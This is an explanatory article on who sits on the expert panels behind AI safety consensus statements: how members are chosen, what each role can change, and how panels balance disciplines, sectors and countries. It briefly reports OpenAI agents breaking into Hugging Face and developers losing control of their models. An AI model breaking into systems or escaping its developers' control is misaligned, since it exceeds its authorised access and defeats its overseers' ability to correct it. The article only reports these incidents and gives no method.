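# Who sits on the expert panels that write AI safety consensus statements

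## What the panels are and how people get onto them

Since 2023, governments, the United Nations and scientific organisers have gathered groups of experts to write consensus statements, which set out what the experts broadly agree on about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and which research should come first. Officials who cannot judge the science themselves rely on these statements, partly because of the number of experts named on them.

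Agreement among a hundred experts can depend on whom the organisers invited. AI researchers disagree widely, most of all over catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. An organiser who picked everyone from one side of that dispute would get agreement easily, while one who picked evenly from both sides might get a text too general for anyone to object to. Either document could list a hundred experts, so readers also need to know how the panel members got onto the panel and what each of them could change in the text.

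### Four efforts

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those that run ChatGPT and other chatbots. The UK commissioned it after hosting an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as chair. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, an interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026.

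The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities in technical AI safety, the engineering work of making AI systems behave as intended. It leaves out policy research. More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports the result. After a second meeting in May 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published an updated list and a companion report on the risks of AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight.

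The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and covers the opportunities and risks of AI, except in military uses. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. In September it published a short brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into the online platform Hugging Face, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

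Unlike the other panels, the EU panel advises a regulator. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set the panel's rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The panel's 60 members help the Commission enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. They warn the Commission's AI Office about systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and test models. In October 2026, the Commission convened them for a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

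Bengio belongs to all four. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sat on the committees behind both Singapore documents and is an ordinary member of the EU panel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU panel, and Nicolas Moës, his vice-chair, both took part in the 2025 Singapore meeting. Ó hÉigeartaigh also reviewed drafts of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Because of this overlap, agreement between two of these bodies is weaker evidence than agreement between two wholly separate groups.

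### Four routes onto a panel

Governments nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts of the International AI Safety Report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the rules for the first edition, under which each nation present at the Bletchley summit names a representative and the UN names one more. These rules set no qualifications for nominees. By 2026 the panel had nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

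Government nominees don't have to work for the government. In the UK government's July 2025 list for the *International AI Safety Report*, Brazil's nominee was a computer science professor at the University of São Paulo, while Canada's was the country's Chief Science Advisor. Australia had not yet named anyone.

As chair, Bengio appoints the report's writers and senior advisers. The secretariat recruits them and advises him. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the government body that tests AI models, hosted the secretariat for the first edition (UK government, 2025). Under the 2024 rules, the chair should draw on a range of backgrounds but is otherwise free to choose. One person can assemble a coherent team quickly, but the team then depends heavily on whom that person knows and thinks highly of. The UK government also chose the chair, so it influenced the selection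 without naming any writers itself.

Participants in the Singapore meetings were invited by an organiser. The 2025 document had a planning committee of eight academics, and the 2026 one had a steering committee of 14. The larger committee included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by companies that train the most capable AI models. The 2026 secretariat came from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and two nonprofits, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. The process notes in both editions describe how drafts circulated and how many countries participants came from, but give no criteria for the guest list. Outsiders can therefore see who came, but not who declined or was never invited.

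The UN and the EU both invited anyone qualified to apply, then selected from the applicants. The UN's call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries for 40 seats, or about 65 per seat. The selectors looked first for outstanding expertise, then weighed range of disciplines, geography, gender and the inclusion of developing countries, with "due consideration" to nominations from member states. The Secretary-General sent the General Assembly a list of 40 names, so the members were in effect chosen before the list reached the Assembly.

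The EU's selectors had less freedom. The European Commission's call required applicants to have a PhD or equivalent experience and to be independent of any AI provider. The Commission must also appoint between one and three nationals of each EU member state and of each of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, provided that suitable people apply and the panel still covers the expertise it needs. If all 30 countries have a qualified applicant, one national from each would fill half of the 60 seats. Nationals of these countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, which leaves at most 12 for everyone else.

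An open call does widen the pool. It also leaves out anyone who never applies, and somebody still has to choose.

The routes differ partly because the convenors wanted different things. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, describes two competing needs in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Letting governments nominate members serves the first need, and having a scientist appoint them serves the second. The UN tries to meet both by holding an open call and considering member states' nominations.

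### What each role can change

A list of contributors can include both someone who wrote a chapter and someone who read it once. People listed in the International AI Safety Report differ widely in how much they contributed.

The chair and the writers have most of the power. The 2024 rules give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team, under his leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. Scope may be the largest of these powers, because a reviewer can improve an existing chapter much more easily than restore a missing one. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, a choice that Bengio says followed extensive consultation. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition addressed.

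Senior advisers are established researchers whom the chair picks to guide the writers and comment on a consolidated draft. They lend the report standing but do not sign off on its conclusions. In the 2026 report's disclaimer, Bengio and colleagues warn that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual in the writing or advisory groups.

Government nominees have limited say over the text. For the 2026 edition, the Expert Advisory Panel "provided technical feedback only". Under the more detailed 2024 rules, nominees were to meet at least twice and see a near-final version, and the chair and secretariat were to try to bring them to consensus. If that failed, the chair would decide, and a nominee who still disagreed could have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

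The UK government presented its principles as inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but governments in the IPCC approve the summary of each report line by line. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a middle option for the UN, in which an Advisory Council could change the annual report's wording to win political support, with a two-thirds majority for each amendment. The actual UN panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, so its 40 members have more control over their text than the Expert Advisory Panel's nominees have over theirs.

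Reviewers comment from outside the panel. The 2026 International AI Safety Report had industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as several dozen civil society organisations and many informal reviewers. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". The list of reviewers doesn't show how much any one company changed the report.

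Participants at the Singapore conference had a more active part. In 2025 the planning committee wrote a consultation draft, and everyone attending could comment on it, in writing and in person, over several rounds. Song and colleagues present the outcome as points of broad consensus, and contributors gave their views as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. The process notes mention no vote. Participants could argue for adding or rewording items, but the committee probably had more influence because it wrote the first draft.

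The EU panel needs a simple majority to issue a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model, because of the possible consequences for the company. A member leading a task needs the backing of a third of the panel to ask the Commission to demand information from a company. The Commission appoints the people who carry out each task, in consultation with the panel's chair, though members can also start work on their own initiative.

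Signatories have the least influence over wording, because they can only choose whether to add their names to a finished text. In October 2026, 463 experts from 34 countries signed an open letter asking developers to keep AI models with hacking abilities off the internet by default, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. That number shows how many people accepted the letter's wording, but not what they would have written themselves.

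### How to count the people

The counts in the following sections group people by sector, discipline, nationality and place of work, and prior stance. Roles also need to be counted separately, because a single total would give a lead writer and an informal reviewer the same weight.

Sector means the kind of employer (university, frontier company, other company, government, nonprofit or international organisation). Discipline means the field a person works in, which can be hard to tell from the published lists. The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists both Daron Acemoglu, an economist, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) without giving their fields.

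Panel members' nationality and place of work often differ. The 2026 report lists Maksym Andriushchenko, who led one of its chapters, under an institute in Tübingen, Germany. The EU panel's list, which goes by nationality, lists him as Ukrainian. The UN and the EU both apply their caps by nationality, so a panel with many nationalities may still draw many of its members from a few research centres.

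Prior stance means what a person had publicly said about catastrophic risk before joining, in signed statements, papers or interviews. Guesses based on a person's employer or friends do not count. Someone with no public statement counts as unknown, not sceptical. A signature on the October 2026 letter does not show what a UN panel member thought before February, because months of work on the panel may have changed their mind.

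Dan Hendrycks's listings show how easily a count of panelists by sector can go wrong. Song and colleagues list him in the 2025 Singapore Consensus under xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list him under the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023. Between the two, he appears as an informal reviewer of the International AI Safety Report, with no affiliation. A comparison of the two Singapore lists would therefore show one fewer participant from a frontier company and one more from a nonprofit. But Hendrycks already ran the Center for AI Safety when he became an adviser to xAI in 2023, so either affiliation could have been listed in 2025, and the change may reflect only which one was recorded.

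Max Tegmark, who sat on both Singapore committees, is likewise listed under MIT in 2025 and the Future of Life Institute in 2026, though he had long held posts at both. The printed affiliation is still the best basis for a total, because any reader can check it. But when two or three people appear to change sectors from one year to the next, it may be only their listed affiliations that changed. Any second tie that would change how a reader interprets the count needs to be named alongside it.

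## Specialists in frontier AI or a wider range of disciplines

Under the UK government's 2024 rules for the International AI Safety Report, writers should come from a range of backgrounds. The rules don't specify how many should be specialists in frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and how many should be lawyers, sociologists, safety engineers or others who study what happens once people start using a technology. The disagreement over this mix is partly about speed and competence, but the harder part is whether deciding what counts as a safety problem is a technical job.

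### The case for specialists

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, proposed splitting the international assessment of AI in two. The UN would run a broad assessment, and a separate body, led mainly by independent scientists, would publish a yearly report only on the risks of advanced AI. Carnegie argued that the second report needs people who can work quickly and in technical depth, because the technology changes fast, its effects could be very large and the science is unusually hard. It said that giving both jobs to one organisation would put the narrower report's "speed, focus, and independence" at risk. Carnegie also wanted more countries involved than in the UK-led report, so favouring specialists need not mean favouring those from rich countries.

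The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report shows how fast a text on frontier models goes out of date. The writers finished on 5 December 2024. Before publication in late January, OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, which beat every earlier model on several hard tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. In a note at the front of the edition that the UK government published, Bengio wrote that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought one of these results out of reach. Somebody had to judge within weeks what o3 meant for the report's conclusions. Only people who already knew the tests could do that, though by Bengio's account many of them had misjudged the pace of progress.

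Specialists also have an advantage in sorting good evidence from bad. The 2024 rules ask writers to cite only high-quality work, but accept that some sources will not be peer-reviewed because the field moves too quickly, so writers must judge quality themselves. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety, so they gathered most of their 1,780 safety papers from the websites of labs and individual researchers. They note that the newest work often appears first as preprints or blog posts. Newcomers therefore have few of the usual signals about what to trust.

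British officials accepted the argument for technical specialists early. In 2023 the UK set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of its AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's progress report, as quoted by the Edinburgh Futures Institute, called technical evaluations "critical" and said the government was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed". The Edinburgh institute agreed that the government needed these experts but objected to treating technical expertise alone as a way to achieve safety.

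The argument for choosing specialists in frontier AI is most convincing for the chapters on what models can do, and much less so for the chapter on jobs, where the relevant experts are economists. Even on cyberattacks, knowing that a model can write working malware isn't enough to predict who will use it, against whom, or whether the victims will recover.

### The case for breadth

The best-known argument for a wider range of disciplines is *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit. Its writers were Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had been acting director of the White House science office. They argued that AI companies were funding safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Governments were turning to the same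 young field for answers, but Lazar and Nelson thought its technical agenda could not address the critical questions. They called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which treats a model, its users and the organisations around it as one system. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* later summed this up as placing the risks of a technical system within the larger social systems that contain it.

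If they are right, a panel of model specialists will make predictable mistakes, however good its members are. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats this as a question of jurisdiction. It argues that journalists, companies and research funders ask an unrepresentative group of elite developers how to fix problems caused by the developers' own inventions. This adds to the technology industry's existing power over public institutions. It also leaves the problem to people trained only in its technical side, although harm from complex systems usually comes from technology and organisations together.

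Engineers who build aircraft and chemical plants have thought this way for decades. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, a reading list that begins with Lazar and Nelson, uses that history in its argument. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology works in this tradition, which engineers call system safety. A week after the 2025 edition appeared, his *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) went through its glossary and identified places where he thought the writers' training had shaped the text.

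The glossary defines a "system" as AI models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters, which leaves out the user. It defines the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that this defines reliability, which engineers can measure in a single component, whereas safety is a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and procedures. He gives the example of a very accurate facial recognition system, which is reliable but dangerous in the wrong hands because it works so well. Conversely, aviation weather forecasts are often wrong, but flights stay safe because pilots train for sudden changes and receive new measurements on the way.

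If a system is defined as ending at the interface, staff training, operating rules and bans on some uses fall outside it, and most of the remaining remedies are changes to the model. Dobbe found this understandable, since software engineers and computer scientists dominate the field and use the tools they know. He also complained that the writers listed risks without explaining how they chose them or whether the list was complete.

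His own account weakens the charge a little. He acknowledges that the 2025 edition covered competition between companies and the gap between what companies and governments know, and that it recommended system safety approaches at the start of its third chapter. He complains that this recommendation never reached the executive summary. The writers also titled that chapter "Technical approaches to risk management", so some of the narrowness was a stated choice.

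Lazar and Nelson's side doesn't propose to replace the technical researchers, but who should write the statements remains in dispute. In November 2023 Lazar helped to organise a workshop that brought together AI safety researchers and researchers on fairness, accountability and transparency, as Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes. Rishi Bommasani, who has helped to write every edition of the International AI Safety Report, took part. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, a co-host, reports Lazar's conclusion that technical work must be combined with an equally solid understanding of incentives and power.

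### Safety research as a closed community

Later critics have worried more about how well the specialists know one another than about missing disciplines. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the field's online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described a close-knit community with its own jargon. Many of its members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, and from longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. The community relied on trust and reputation, had more influence over policy than its size would suggest and risked becoming a monoculture.

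*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines who writes papers together and reports that more than 80% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination. If the two fields were equal in size and people paired up at random, about half would stay within one field. The few links between the fields depend on a handful of people, and removing even a small number of them from the network leaves the fields far more separate. Because the figure describes both fields, a panel of ethics researchers would also be drawn from a mostly closed group.

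*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes safety research as expanding, in response to the early criticism, into system safety and the technical side of AI governance. In the most detailed comparison of the safety and ethics literatures, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harm that had already happened, and the safety papers with risks from future capabilities, but both raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Some of the difference may come from how the papers were selected, because the ethics papers came from conference proceedings and most of the safety papers from a chosen list of labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

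*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes openness as the remedy, with mandatory publication of research materials and disclosure of adversarial tests, so that outsiders can check the community's claims. This would help outsiders test claims about models, such as whether a model resists a certain attack, but it can't do much about topics that the writers decided to leave out. The hazard analysis method in *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) comes closer to solving that problem. Analysts begin by listing every kind of loss they want to prevent and agreeing the list with the people concerned. This doesn't guarantee that the list is thorough, but it makes omissions visible, so that others can object to them.

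Carnegie's two-body proposal would assign narrow questions to one body and broad questions to the other. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel now divide the work in roughly that way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this kind of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence", in which one group handles fairness, the other handles alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), and neither looks at how the two interact. They argue that this avoids conflict but can leave problems that belong to both fields unaddressed. A biased model that is also hard to control is a likely example.

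### Who wrote the report

The contributor lists allow a rough test of the criticisms. The tables below cover the senior advisers and everyone who wrote under Bengio, a group of 30 people in January 2025 (a scientific lead, a lead writer and a writing group of 28) and 33 in February 2026. Employers are taken from the lists published by the UK government and by Bengio and colleagues.

| Employer | Writers 2025 | Writers 2026 | Senior advisers 2025 | Senior advisers 2026 |
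|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 17 | 14 | 21 | 17 |
| Research institute | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety nonprofit or similar group | 7 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| General policy institute | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Government, international or professional body | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Independent, or no current employer given | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Company | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 33 | 32 | 24 |

The third row includes groups that work mainly on AI's risks, governance or progress, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research and Epoch AI. It also includes the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which studies extreme risks more generally. General policy institutes, such as the Carnegie Endowment and the British think tank Demos, work on many other subjects. The placement of Telic Research, which employs one 2026 writer, is the least certain.

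The lists don't give anyone's field, so the next table goes by people's published work and the posts they have held.

| Main field | Writers 2025 | Writers 2026 | Senior advisers 2025 | Senior advisers 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and engineering | 16 | 10 | 23 | 16 |
| Policy, law, philosophy and social science | 8 | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Economics and forecasting of AI progress | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
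| Biology and biosecurity | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 33 | 32 | 24 |

Some people fit either of two rows. Chinasa Okolo, a writer in 2025, has a doctorate in computer science but wrote for the Brookings Institution, a policy institute. Ben Bucknall, who led a chapter in 2026, works on the technical side of governance. Moving two or three such people would change the totals but not the overall trend.

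By this count, computer scientists and engineers fell from just over half of the writers to fewer than a third. Their share was even larger in the interim edition. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) listed 17 writers under Bengio, about 12 of them from computer science. Dobbe's remark about the dominance of computer scientists fits that first team much better than the latest one.

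However, having fewer computer scientists was only part of what the critics wanted. Safety nonprofits and similar groups gained three seats between 2025 and 2026, while universities lost three. Most of the 2026 writers from outside computing already specialised in AI governance or AI risk, and hardly any came from law, sociology or public health. A philosopher or policy analyst can belong to the same close-knit community as a machine learning researcher. Knowing where someone works doesn't establish what they believe, so the table can't prove that the 2026 writers all think alike. It does show that choosing writers with different degrees doesn't ensure that they come from different professional circles.

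### Who left and who joined

Of the 28 members of the 2025 writing group, 13 were still on the writing team a year later: Bommasani, Stephen Casper, Philip Fox, Anson Ho, Sayash Kapoor, Sam Manning, Vasilios Mavroudis, Jessica Newman, Kwan Yee Ng, Girish Sastry, Elizabeth Seger, Lucia Velasco and Nicole Wheeler. Fifteen left and 20 joined. Sören Mindermann, the 2025 scientific lead, and Daniel Privitera, the 2025 lead writer, advised Bengio until July 2025 and then became consultants to the team. Stephen Clare, a researcher with no listed employer, and Carina Prunkl, a philosopher at the French research institute Inria, had taken over as lead writers by November, when the UK government published an update to the report.

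Most of the people who left were among the earliest recruits. Apart from Mindermann and Privitera, 15 people wrote the interim edition. All of them stayed for the first full edition, but only four remained in 2026. Of the 13 people who joined for the full edition, nine remained.

Eleven of the 15 people who left were computer scientists. Among them, Emma Strubell had measured the energy used to train AI models. Deborah Raji studies audits and accountability, Hoda Heidari fairness, Shayne Longpre the origins of training data, and Okolo the effects of AI in developing countries. A table of disciplines would list all five under computing, but by Lazar and Nelson's argument they are exactly the kind of people a panel should have. The others included specialists in language models, such as Yejin Choi, and in attacks on machine learning systems, such as Florian Tramèr. The departures made the team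 less dominated by computer science, but also removed several of its experts on harm to particular groups of people.

Neither edition explains why anyone left. Some may have been too busy. The narrower scope of the 2026 edition also reduced the need for experts on bias, copyright or environmental impacts. The lists alone can't show whether the topics or the people changed first.

Fourteen of the 20 newcomers came from outside computing. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research nonprofit Forethought, study how advanced AI could change society and who would hold power afterwards. Richard Moulange works on biosecurity, Malcolm Murray on risk management and Cameron Jones, a cognitive scientist, on whether people can tell AI from humans in conversation. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, specialises in China's AI industry and US-China dialogue. He also writes with his Carnegie colleague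 Jane Munga, a senior adviser who works on technology policy in Africa (Singer and Munga, 2026).

Several of the new writers had worked on the divide between safety and ethics. Prunkl had written about it with Jess Whittlestone in 2020, and *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* cites that work on past conflict between the camps. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and co-author of the map of 3,550 papers, joined the writing group. She and Bálint Gyevnár had reviewed 383 safety papers, and in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* she drew on that review to argue for an agenda that puts measurable present risks first but keeps unlikely catastrophes in view. Shalaleh Rismani, a co-author of the hazard-analysis method, became one of four core writers. Dobbe and AJung Moon, the method's third author, commented on the draft as informal reviewers.

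The organisers did not shut their critics out. At least one part of the 2026 edition seems a little closer to what Dobbe wanted. The third chapter, now titled simply "Risk management", has sections on institutional challenges and on making society more resilient. The newcomers, or the criticism itself, may have contributed to this. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* notes that the 2025 edition had already recognised the need for system safety, after critiques by Dobbe and by Raji, who was on the writing team at the time.

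### Where the senior advisers fit

Much of the disciplinary range comes from the senior advisers, a group that has changed far less. Twenty-three of the 24 advisers in 2026 had also served in 2025, and the only addition was Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Eight computer scientists left, as did Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, an economist at the International Monetary Fund. All seven advisers from policy, law and the social sciences stayed.

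Nelson, who co-wrote the best-known case for breadth, is one of them and has been an adviser since the first, interim edition. Lazar appears on none of the three lists. Arvind Narayanan, another adviser since 2024, and his Princeton colleagues Kapoor and Edward Felten are computer scientists, according to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. Felten left after 2025. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu joined for the 2025 edition and stayed for 2026.

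Under the 2024 rules, only government nominees have the right to a printed dissent. As a senior adviser, Nelson could have objected to a chapter in every edition without readers learning of it.

The roles of adviser and writer may be less separate than the lists suggest. Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* reports that Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's government nominee, said Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had become part of the "core writing group". She appears on the published list as a senior adviser. Seoighe may have used the wrong term, or some advisers may have drafted text.

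### Frontier companies as reviewers

According to the printed affiliations, no writer of any of the three editions worked for a frontier company. Pascale Fung was a senior adviser to the first two, but according to both lists she contributed before moving to Meta. Companies took part as reviewers, though the interim edition names none. In 2025 the UK government listed 14 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and smaller model developers such as Cohere and the Chinese company Zhipu. By 2026 there were 18. OpenAI had joined and Zhipu had gone, leaving no Chinese developer on the list. Elon Musk's xAI was not listed in either year.

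Company staff also took part as individuals. Bengio and colleagues (2026) name about 70 informal reviewers without giving their employers. The list includes Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Ben Garfinkel, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South, who were writers in 2025, are also on it.

It is hard to establish how much influence a reviewer has. The UK government's web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content", but also that industry leaders gave valuable input and that the chair and writers included feedback "where needed". Taken literally, these statements conflict, because a comment that changes a sentence influences the content. The government presumably meant that no company could insist on a change, which fits the rules.

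AI Forum New Zealand, an industry association, was one of 80 organisations invited to comment on the 2025 edition, according to its *Shaping Global AI Safety*. It set up a committee of eight because the draft was confidential. The committee asked for more on how AI affects Māori and other indigenous peoples, on privacy and intellectual property, and on what happens when AI merges with technologies such as robotics. The finished edition names only 33 civil society and industry reviewers. The other invitees may have declined, never replied or preferred not to be named.

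Outsiders cannot trace what became of these comments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, but the International AI Safety Report contains no such record. Companies may well influence the report more than other reviewers do, since they know things about their own models that the writers cannot check. A record of their comments would therefore be more useful than a record of anyone else's.

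One comment did lead to a visible change. Seoighe said that Ireland had objected to early drafts for neglecting AI's effect on human rights, and that the writers addressed this in later versions. He was a government nominee with the right to a printed dissent, and he was asking for an addition, the easiest kind of change to grant.

Reviewers from outside government have less bargaining power and usually join later. For the 2026 edition, subject experts read early drafts, while companies and civil society groups read a consolidated draft. Five of the roughly 30 civil society reviewers had a colleague on the writing team: the Alan Turing Institute, Carnegie, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI. AI Forum New Zealand had no one on the team. It also reviewed the 2026 edition, after Bengio had removed the sections on bias, privacy and copyright.

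## Seats for governments and world regions

New Zealand and 29 other countries each had a government seat on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report. Gill Jolly, chief science adviser at the country's business ministry, held the New Zealand seat in 2025. AI Forum New Zealand, by contrast, could comment on the report only because the organisers invited it. The UN's selectors also considered geography and states' nominations when they chose 40 panel members from more than 2,600 applicants. People who design these panels disagree about whether governments and regions should get seats, since a panel of the best-informed researchers would look very different.

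### What governments and regions bring

A government can easily ignore a scientific assessment it had no part in. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke points to the IPCC and to IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, as bodies where governments and scientists share the work. Governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. A minister will find it awkward to dispute the findings in a summary that their own officials approved.

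Members of the Expert Advisory Panel have a lighter version of this job. When the UK government published its list of members in July 2025, it asked them to advise the chair and to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". Ministry officials are well placed to promote the findings, whereas a professor may understand them better but must first find someone in government who will listen.

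The case for regional balance has more to do with fairness and local knowledge. Countries without a frontier AI company are still affected by what those companies release, and in different ways. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population does, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. A researcher in California may know a model's test scores well but not how it performs in Khmer. Leslie Teo, a member of the UN panel who runs the programme that builds SEA-LION, a family of open-source language models for Southeast Asia, is much more likely to know.

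Most poorer countries have also had little say elsewhere. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, reports that the UN's earlier High-Level Advisory Body on AI found that 118 of 193 member states were not represented in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. Most of the 118 were in the Global South, a loose term for poorer countries.

These countries want, in part, a different agenda. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, China's representative urged it to treat capacity-building, meaning help for poorer countries to develop their own skills and systems, as a "core issue", according to the UN (2026) summary of the meeting. Specialists in frontier AI would probably not have put that first. It is debatable whether a scientific report should do so, but a panel with nobody from the countries concerned might never discuss the question.

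### Why others object

Nominees may bring their governments' interests with them. Oweke recounts that this worry split the negotiations over the UN panel. Developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose channel for administrative guidance from governments. Richer countries strongly opposed any route for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies.

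Giving governments a strong role also takes time. IPCC assessments run for six to seven years and IPBES assessments for about three. Oweke adds that the IPCC's approval sessions have become harder as climate change has become more politicised. An AI report on either timetable would describe models no longer in use.

Each government chooses its own nominee, and some choose someone who works in diplomacy or administration. In 2025, Türkiye's nominee was the industry ministry's director general for EU and foreign relations, and Italy's was a legal adviser to an undersecretary. A good lawyer can improve a chapter on risk management, but is less likely than a technical expert to catch an error in the account of how developers train a model.

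Defenders of the International AI Safety Report reply that its nominees only give advice, so a badly informed comment does no harm if the writers reject it. But this weakens the original argument for having nominees, because governments have less reason to feel bound by a text that their nominees could not change. Defenders of the UN system reply that its members can change the text but serve in a personal capacity, so they don't speak for their governments. That rules out formal instructions, but it can't remove a member's ties to a state employer or the knowledge that their next job may depend on the same ministry.

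### The Expert Advisory Panel

The January 2025 edition and the July list both give the full membership, with some changes in July. The table sorts members by the post printed next to their names.

| Main post | January 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| University | 5 | 4 |
| Research institute | 3 | 3 |
| Ministry, state agency or government adviser's office | 15 | 15 |
| Government advisory council or committee | 2 | 2 |
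| International organisation (EU, OECD, UN) | 3 | 3 |
| Company | 3 | 2 |
| Other centre or association | 2 | 2 |
| Vacant | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 33 | 33 |

The "other" row contains Indonesia's nominee, from a body that promotes AI research and industry, and Rwanda's nominee, from the country's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The July list shows South Korea's nominee, Kyoung Mu Lee, with the job title of Nigeria's nominee, which must be a copying error. The table counts him under Seoul National University, the affiliation the UK government gave for him in January.

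Half of the 30 countries sent a serving official or government adviser, and eight sent academics or other researchers. Some members could fit either group. Canada's Mona Nemer, New Zealand's Jolly and the UK's Chris Johnson are chief science advisers, and Johnson is a computer scientist by training. Counting these three as researchers would leave 12 officials and 11 researchers. Even then, someone who reads "an international panel of experts" probably imagines more scientists and fewer civil servants.

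The three company employees in January were Hiroaki Kitano of Sony for Japan, José Ramón López Portillo of LobsterTel for Mexico, and Dominic Ligot of CirroLytix for the Philippines. None of the three companies trains frontier models. Bengio had no company employees among his writers, but governments brought in these three through their own seats.

Officials' seats seem to belong to the office rather than the person. Between January and July, the seats of Kenya, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and the OECD each passed from one official to another within the same government or organisation. An official who takes over midway has less time to learn the subject and has not seen the earlier arguments over the draft. Two other seats, Australia's and the Philippines', fell vacant, but both countries returned for the 2026 edition. Australia sent Liming Zhu, a research director at the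 national science agency CSIRO, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

This panel's regional makeup follows from the guest list of the Bletchley summit. The UK invited Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, so three of Africa's 54 countries have seats. Brazil, Chile and Mexico are the only Latin American countries with seats, and Russia has none. In 2025, the World Bank classified 11 of the panel's 30 countries as below high-income.

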